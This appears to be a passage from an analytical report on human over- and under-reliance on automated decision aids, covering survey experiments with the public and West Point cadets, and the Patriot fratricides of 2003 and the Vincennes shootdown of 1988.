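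It is less clear that these percentages measure aversion, bias and good judgement, because a switching rate, like an agreement rate, does not separate good reliance from over-reliance. Few respondents also scored near the top of the scale. The index ran to nearly 0.9, but three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

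Another, more informative analysis counts only switches that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This suggests that some people with more background were better at choosing when to switch, though people who know about AI may also differ in education or in how carefully they do surveys.

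More skilled respondents deferred less. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer on an AI's advice just over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. We would expect this if people knew how good they were at the task. But respondents on average identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, or 53 percent, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Many therefore had good reason to welcome almost any advice.

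Such characteristics also predict any single decision only weakly. A statistical model that included practice score, difficulty, the description of the AI, country and demographic details accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in switching. The figure is low partly because the model did not separate advice that contradicted people's answers from advice that confirmed them. Even so, an army could not use a short questionnaire about AI to identify operators who will defer too much.

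### Are cadets better calibrated?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers counted how often people followed wrong advice in the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets did so in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages seem low partly because the total includes rounds in which the advice was right. In a model restricted to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap,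 which is good evidence that the cadets were less easily misled in this task.

The evidence on under-reliance is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and members of the public did so in 45.1 percent. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice, and that both groups were more prone to aversion than to bias.

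These figures seem to include people who had no correction to reject because the AI agreed with their first answer. According to the paper, the analysis covers advice that contradicted the first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The advice would have been right in about 258 of those rounds, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion among them. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, 77 percent of the time, then the AI confirmed the cadet's answer in about 199 of the 258 rounds, and keeping that answer isn't aversion. On these assumptions, only about 30 of the 229 cases would be real rejections of a correction, out of roughly 59 opportunities. The cadets may have rejected about half of the good corrections, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

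Cadets also responded more than the public did to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public's rate barely changed, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (These rates are about half those in the paper's summary tables, so the contrast is more reliable than the rates themselves.) Paying attention to testing didn't help in this experiment, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often, but it is a good habit for someone who will use real weapons.

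The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses, but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. They seem to have separated their general liking for AI from their trust in a particular answer. General attitudes matter more for policy preferences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found in another nine-country survey that people who consider AI beneficial are more supportive of its military use.

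Defense One (2026) reported the West Point result as reassuring evidence that cadets can be trained to be appropriately sceptical. Kahn and colleagues also think training is a likely explanation, but acknowledge they can't prove it because they did not test the same cadets before and after a course, or compare trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part. The cadets answered in 2025, when chatbots were widely used, three years after the public did.

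The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77 percent right during practice, compared with 52 percent for the matched public. By the rule for disagreements, a cadet with that accuracy should defer only to an aid that does better than 77 percent, while someone who is right 52 percent of the time should defer to almost any useful aid. Some of the cadets' apparent good judgment about AI may therefore be skill at identifying aircraft. The statistical model counts against this explanation, because neither practice score nor AI background significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. But the model covered only 870 rounds, and a practice score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

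### Advice about civilians

Machines can influence cadets' decisions about whose lives to save. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they could save more soldiers by sacrificing more civilians. Saving all the soldiers and none of the civilians led to the fewest deaths overall, about 4 million instead of 6 million.

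The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths. Of the 41 cadets advised by a robot, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. On average, answers moved towards sacrificing more civilians. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Since the dilemma has no agreed right answer, the results can't show over-reliance, but they suggest that the last recommendation an officer hears can affect how the officer weighs civilian lives, and therefore how much evidence the officer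 requires before attacking.

There is also evidence that people sometimes resist a machine's recommendation to attack. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes an experiment with a detailed replica of an AI aid used in military targeting. According to its abstract, as quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

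This does not necessarily contradict the drone experiments, where participants were also less willing to give up an identification of civilians. Greater reluctance is also not always a sign of miscalibrated trust. Suppose an officer believes that an aid's target recommendations are right 80 percent of the time. If a wrongful attack is twice as bad as a missed target, the officer should attack whenever the probability that the recommendation is right exceeds 67 percent. If the attack would also kill a family next door, a mistaken attack might be six times as bad as a missed target, which raises the threshold to 86 percent. The officer should then reject the same recommendation, despite trusting the aid as much as before. An explanation that persuades the officer to accept it improves the decision only if it supplies real evidence about the target.

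### From a survey to an engagement

Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public as participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The later comparison with cadets undermines this argument, because the cadets were far more accurate in practice and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Results from the public are therefore a poor guide to how often a trained crew would follow bad advice, although the same influences might still affect both groups.

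Even the cadets were only answering a survey. They received a small course bonus for completing it, whether or not their answers were right, and wrong answers had no real-world consequences. Their deadline was similar to one in a real engagement, but they identified each aircraft before receiving advice, so they had their own answer to defend, which air-defence operators seldom have. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when an aid fails to flag a real threat, because respondents who received no advice couldn't revise their answers.

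The advice the cadets received was wrong about half the time, whereas a working military aid might be wrong once in several hundred contacts. Automation bias tends to be worse with highly reliable aids, so cadets who resisted poor advice for ten rounds might become less watchful after months with a good aid. An air-defence crew is much more likely to have used its aid for months than for ten rounds.

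## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The US Army taught its Patriot missile crews to trust their system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. Unlike the West Point cadets, who lost nothing by rejecting good advice, a Patriot crew could be killed if it ignored a correct warning.

In 2003, a Patriot battery had a radar, several launchers and a control van from which two people ran engagements. It reported to a battalion command centre. The Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft, but since the Gulf War of 1991 has used it mainly against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. It could also defend itself against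 anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

### What each mode leaves to the crew

Patriot's software tracks and classifies the objects that the radar detects, for example as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. The crew also considers information from other sources, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and judges whether the rules of engagement allow it to fire.

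*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The modes roughly match levels 5 and 6 of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, reproduced in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). At level 5 the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. Patriot is a decision aid in both modes, but if the crew is distracted or undecided, the system fires only in automatic mode.

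Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He reports that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are harder to identify. The Army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews fought them in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. Hawley's main complaint is that this mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

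The Ministry of Defence estimates that the crew that shot down the British aircraft had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments, such as the first detection and the final classification. A crew might manage to ask about friendly aircraft by radio in one minute, but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

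### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply, and the crew fired. The Patriot missile killed both men aboard the Tornado, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* identifies as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

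The RAF's Board of Inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

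The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the power failure disabled every mode, the Tornado would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

Information from outside the battery would probably have given the crew their best chance of catching the error. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Without it, the crew had little information besides the software's label and the missing IFF reply, which the software had already used to classify the track.

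Waiting would probably also have saved the Tornado. The Board found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar cannot know that waiting is safe. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

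### The US Navy F/A-18

Hawley reports that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave people a chance to check each track again.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala as it returned to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley's published account of how this happened disagrees with Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

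| | Central Command | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the crews saw | White's jet, which they took for a missile | A false missile track caused by radar interference |
| What led to the launch | The command centre ordered two missiles fired | The command centre ordered launchers to "ready", and a battery in automatic mode fired |
| Discipline | None warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order |

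The two versions of what the crews saw may be compatible. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that Patriot radars close to each other and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. White's jet could therefore have caused a ghost track. The interceptor switches on its own seeker near the target, and Hawley thinks it detected no missile there and homed in on the jet.

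According to Central Command, one battery reported a missile, the command centre also designated the track as a missile, and then a second battery reported a missile heading for its position. The operators became "increasingly confident" as the reports agreed. If the same jet or the same interference caused all the reports, they were not independent, and the operators had less reason for confidence than they thought. Participants in the drone experiments also became more confident when a robot agreed with them at random.

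Neither account gives an IFF result for White's jet. If the track was a ghost, a missing reply would have meant little, because a ghost has no transponder. Central Command's summary also did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for something much faster. According to Hawley, the Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort after the launch, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight.

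On Hawley's account, the officer gave the order only to prepare, not because he had decided to believe the label. He either did not know or forgot that batteries in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. He needed to know that the order would make the batteries fire, and better calibrated trust in Patriot's labels would have helped only if it had made him doubt the track before giving the order.

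### Two of eleven engagements

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. Ding counts three of 12, or 25 percent, by including a friendly-fire incident in which a Patriot battery was the target. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, causing no casualties.

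The 18 percent figure is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not the share of wrong labels that crews acted on. It is also a very imprecise estimate of the system's long-run error rate, because it rests on two errors in 11 engagements. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

Much of the high error rate per engagement came from how far friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements in 30 days, or more than 4,000 flights for each enemy missile. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. If they had engaged 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements.

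The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's largely automatic procedures as what one would need for "heavy missile attacks", though it gives no figures for how many missiles or friendly aircraft the designers expected. In such an attack, a crew that stops to question how the system labels each target may let missiles through. In Iraq, crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone.

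### What the crews could have known

The crews lacked knowledge about all three of Lee and See's bases of trust, although others in the Army or at the manufacturer already had much of that knowledge.

The gap in *performance* was that crews did not know how often, or when, Patriot mislabelled aircraft. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown this problem, and Ding adds that testers had specifically identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and warnings about it were not included in training or procedures, so crews could go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

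Ding also writes that operators and pilots knew Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe, and that pilots feared flying where Patriots were tracking because the radars often locked on to them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hawley, because a crew can know that identification is unreliable without knowing which labels to doubt or what to do about them. It would have been more useful to warn crews that a friendly aircraft descending towards its base could look like an anti-radiation missile, and that the label might change within seconds.

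Patriot's reputation rested on its apparent success against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991. In 2003, nine of the ten US shots at tracks labelled as ballistic missiles were correct. The only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but a good record against ballistic missiles was no reason to trust the anti-radiation missile label. The crews' trust needed to vary more by label, a property Lee and See call functional specificity.

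*Process* failures concerned how the system assigned labels and what it did with them. Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The RAF's Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crews also needed to understand that the label already took a missing IFF reply into account, and that several stations could repeat the same mistake. In the F/A-18's case, the officer in the command centre misjudged what the automatic mode would do.

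The failure of *purpose* was that crews used procedures designed for a heavy missile attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The RAF's Board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms or the particular threat from Iraq. This failure would have remained even if every component had worked. A crew that knew the system's error rate in tests could still have trusted it too much in Iraq, as the earlier base-rate examples showed.

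### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He described the crews' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and complained of "absolute trust in automation" and a lack of vigilance.

Hawley's team read the inquiries' documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They concluded that designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. The Army assumed that crews would make up for the known classification errors, but never tested this. Crews practised set drills until they were good at them, and evaluators took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews with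 this training and little experience had the authority to reject a wrong classification but little idea of when to do so.

Hawley later described an automated system with an inadequately trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system". He has also complained that officials and developers claim human control when they have little more than "a warm body" at the console.

The evidence supports his explanation better for the Army as an organisation than for either crew. Vane did not want another step-by-step study of the shootdowns, and the team worked more than a year later, mostly from documents and interviews. It had no measurements of how much the operators trusted Patriot when they fired. The crew that shot down the Tornado clearly relied too much on the label, but the case for automation bias is weaker because the IFF result gave them no reason to doubt the label and they had little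 else to check.

Hawley's account has the advantage that he made the argument before the events, in a 1992 paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. Hawley says a senior specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

### Did better training fix the problem?

As a first remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Army Patriot units in Iraq, forbade them to fire without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission. The rule prevented more wrongful shots but also made Patriot nearly useless against a real missile. It forced crews to under-rely on the system, which did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came.

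The Army then accepted that the system could be wrong and tried to improve the crews' judgement. It added oversight to the firing decision, and trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system about a classification. The Defense Science Board had recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

In a 2006 operational test, the Army tried out new Patriot software intended to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq, along with a new coordination centre in each battalion, similar to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare for months. The unit completed its scheduled training, but its crews got inadequate feedback on their mistakes and did not reach the required level of performance. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that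 lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that operators of the new version needed more than the Army's training standard provided.

In 2007 Hawley was fairly hopeful, because the Army planned to replace some drills with practice in active thinking. Ten years later, he was more doubtful. The Army had mostly added material to old courses without making them much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

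By then Hawley also doubted that anyone could train a crew adequately for this job. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then stepping in within seconds, and he called it unreasonable in many respects to expect them to do so dependably. He warns that simulators only partly solve the problem, because trainers have trouble recreating the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene.

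These doubts come from one experienced observer and date from 2017, so they may not describe crews today. Hawley also doesn't report how often retrained crews catch wrong labels or reject correct ones. The new training may have made crews better at telling wrong labels from correct ones, or only more suspicious of every label, which would reduce fratricide but let more enemy missiles through.

### Software and missing equipment

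Ding puts less weight on the crews and more on how the Pentagon buys software. Developers usually follow a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements first and hear from users mainly in the final tests, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. He argues that Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the system this way and left operators to cope with the faults.

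The Patriot system had also failed in 1991, when a battery did not intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they had not made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. Because the error was a miss rather than a false alarm, the crew could not have prevented it by being more sceptical when the system labelled a target hostile.

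The British findings also support an explanation based on equipment. The RAF's Board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, and only one concerned firing doctrine and crew training. Others included the software's criteria, the battery's isolation, the missing Mode 1 codes, the Tornado's broken IFF, and flight routes planned without regard to the Patriot batteries' positions. The Board did not rank these factors, but it concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board likewise found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

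Ding argues that, with so little time and information, more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much. This is only partly convincing for the Tornado. If the crew really had a minute, they could probably have avoided the error just by waiting. But they had learned to fire early, and a habit of waiting would have exposed them to a real anti-radiation missile. Someone had to weigh those risks before the war and tell crews how long to wait.

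Hawley and Ding disagree less than their difference in emphasis suggests. Hawley traces the crews' errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier, and he also criticises the waterfall process. Ding's evidence that a different process would be safer is fairly weak. His example of success is software that the Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, a task that did not require anyone to tell enemies from friends in seconds.

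Missing equipment and overly broad classification criteria seem to explain more of the Tornado's loss than the Patriot crew's psychology does. A working IFF or narrower criteria would probably have prevented it, whatever the crew believed about the system. Trust matters more in explaining why the Army thought it safe to let an isolated battery fire based on the system's classification and a missing IFF reply. The commanders and trainers who wrote that policy were among those whose trust most needed calibrating, and they had far longer than a minute to decide.

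### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. Early accounts attributed the losses to ground-based air defences, but press sources later blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If the later version is right, a pilot fired the shots rather than a missile battery like those in Iraq. Neither version establishes what any decision aid displayed or recommended, so the incident doesn't yet support any conclusion about trust in automation.

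## Aegis cruisers: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

In July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, even though their ship's computers held correct data about it. Their mistake was almost the opposite of that made by the Patriot crews in Iraq, who fired because their system had labelled friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. The *Vincennes* used Aegis, the Navy's main air-defence system. So did the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which shot down a US fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024, when equipment that should have identified the fighter was faulty.

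### What Aegis does and what people set in advance

Aegis links a long-range radar, an IFF interrogator and the ship's missiles through a set of computers. The computers give each contact a track number, follow it, and share its position and altitude with other ships over a data link. They don't recognise types of aircraft, so people have to judge what a contact is. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted this limitation in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

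Commanders can make some of those judgements in advance by giving the computers standing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. On the *Vincennes*, one rule had the computers send an IFF query once a minute to contacts more than five nautical miles away. Another had them label unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots. Other rules had them alert the crew when a contact came within a set distance. One of the ship's short-range guns was in automatic mode, but the crew had put it on "hold fire". Only the captain or his tactical action officer could authorise a missile launch.

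None of the software's identification rules fitted an airliner flying at 380 knots. An operator gave the airliner its first label, following a written order from the regional command for ships to identify every contact coming from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy".

That order did not account for the base rate. The airliner's airport, Bandar Abbas, served both civilian and military aircraft. Civilian departures were scheduled at six times that day, while fighters had flown 25 two-plane patrols from there in the first half of June, or fewer than four aircraft a day. On those figures, the label would have been wrong for more than half of departures, even counting every fighter as an attacker. An aircraft that took off during a battle was more suspicious than usual, but the label was the same on a quiet day. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, ordered a correction to this guidance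 after the shootdown.

### The seven minutes of Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July, the *Vincennes* and the frigate *Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. They had been firing for about four minutes when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Investigators reconstructed what followed from the cruiser's data tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events |
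|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The *Vincennes* sends the first warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain gets permission to fire if the aircraft ignores warnings |
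| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, the captain starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | Five seconds into this minute, he turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was also directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, books and equipment flew off the desks in the control room.

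The report of an F-14 came from an IFF reading. The airliner was transmitting code 6760 throughout in Mode III, which airliners and military aircraft both use. But on a separate indicator, an operator also saw a Mode II code, 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. That indicator did not automatically follow a moving contact. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off and left the indicator set to the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The investigators think it picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computers never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

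From then on, the large screen showed the contact as an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the schedule of commercial flights, and the sailor wrongly reported that it listed no matching flight. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Another officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody changed the label.

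The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but held off because the ship had not detected any radar signals that an attacking fighter might send. Until about 20 seconds before he turned the key, the range and altitude figures that reached him were correct. The airliner did not descend before the missile hit it, but in those last seconds the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the senior officers informed about air contacts, began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting.

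The error also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said the aircraft was outside its air corridor and diving, at an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

### Tests that an airliner would fail

The captain gave weight to the aircraft's failure to answer warnings. The *Vincennes* and the frigate *Sides* sent nine warnings. Five used a military distress frequency, although the regional command's briefing for new ships had said that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The other four used the international distress frequency, but most addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed, so a pilot had to work out that the warning was for him. The ships had only one radio that could reach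 civilian air traffic controllers, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

An aircraft's silence when challenged by radio suggests an attacker only if harmless aircraft usually answer, so it is hardly evidence on a frequency that airliners don't answer. The crews also had little experience of how airliners responded. In the month before the shootdown, only two of the 150 challenges that US ships in the area issued to aircraft were to commercial flights.

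The captain's other test had the same weakness. At 20 miles he approved pointing a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which a fighter pilot might notice and take as a warning, but airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar. In any case, the crew did not manage to switch it on. One operator pressed the request button more than 20 times, but the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation, and the system assigned the radar only after the captain had turned the firing key.

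### Correct data that the crew did not use

The investigation concluded that Aegis worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in its computers. In the terms used for the Patriot shootdowns, the crew under-relied on the aid's altitude and IFF data and over-relied on one reading from a separate indicator. A single rating of their trust in "Aegis" would hide this difference between parts of the equipment.

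The officers' trust in each other mattered more. The captain's air-defence adviser accepted the reports of a descent and passed them on as fact, though the console in front of him showed the altitude rising. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people and thought them reliable. The captain had similar confidence in the adviser, and normally left the altitude figures to his operators because they were better trained to read them. Each had good reasons to trust the next person, but between them they had no independent check on the altitude.

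The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the outcome. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that altitude alone was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet, nine miles away, could still have attacked. He also argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

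Crowe's argument is hard to reconcile with what the captain did. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because one piece of evidence, the lack of radar signals, did not fit an attack. A climb, a civilian IFF code and no F-14 label would have given him three more reasons to doubt that it was attacking. If Crowe is right that none of this would have mattered, the fault lay mainly in a policy that allowed the ship to shoot down almost any unidentified aircraft that flew towards it and did not answer, and better calibrated trust could not have corrected that policy.

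The commander of the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He saw it at 11,000 feet, and his reasons included how far it would pass from his ship, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, and the lack of radar signals. Some of his crew had read its IFF code and thought it was a commercial flight. But the aircraft was not flying directly at the *Sides*, and the frigate was not in a gunfight, so this shows only that a crew in a calmer position could read the situation correctly.

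### Stress and expectation, or the display?

Two Navy medical specialists helped the investigators explain the false reports of a descent. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The petty officer already believed that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would probably dive. But the specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and nobody could test their explanation.

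The adviser's testimony gives some support to the explanation that people misread the aircraft because they expected an attack. He recalled that it seemed to veer towards the *Montgomery* after the captain approved using the fire-control radar. But its recorded course hardly changed, and the radar was not yet on, so he apparently saw a threatening reaction to something that had not happened. Unlike a missing altitude display, expecting an attack can explain that error.

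Other explanations rely less on psychology. The investigators thought that the petty officer might have confused range with altitude when reading his console, or might have given only the range, which listeners took for altitude. Because the range of an approaching aircraft always falls, someone who heard "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" without units could easily have imagined an aircraft losing a thousand feet at a time. Four crew members believed that the aircraft was descending, but they shared the same voice channels and may not have reached that belief independently. Some of their memories probably came from after the missile struck, since several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the wreck passed through about half a minute after the hit.

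The change of track number could also have caused confusion. At 06:51 a British warship began using 4474, the airliner's old number, for a friendly strike aircraft to the south-east. A minute later, an operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds. The computers were then tracking the strike aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots. The *Vincennes* later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 385. The investigators ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no other aircraft shared the airliner's new number, 4131. Someone could still have looked up the old number and read the strike aircraft's speed, but there is no proof that anyone did.

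The display made all these errors harder to catch. Four large screens in front of the senior officers showed each contact's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. Altitude appeared only as a number on individual consoles, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to see a trend. Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci visited a mock-up of the room and thought the captain should not have to keep looking from one display to another. Crowe recommended studying an "ascending" or "descending" marker for the large screen.

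Checking the reported descent would have been quick. The petty officer reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which at the aircraft's speed is more than 100 feet a second. The computers recorded a climb of about 30 feet a second between 16 and 10 miles. Two looks at the altitude, five seconds apart, would have shown a rise of about 150 feet instead of a fall of more than 500. The adviser had time for that, but he had to think of it while talking to the regional command by radio, with the petty officer shouting.

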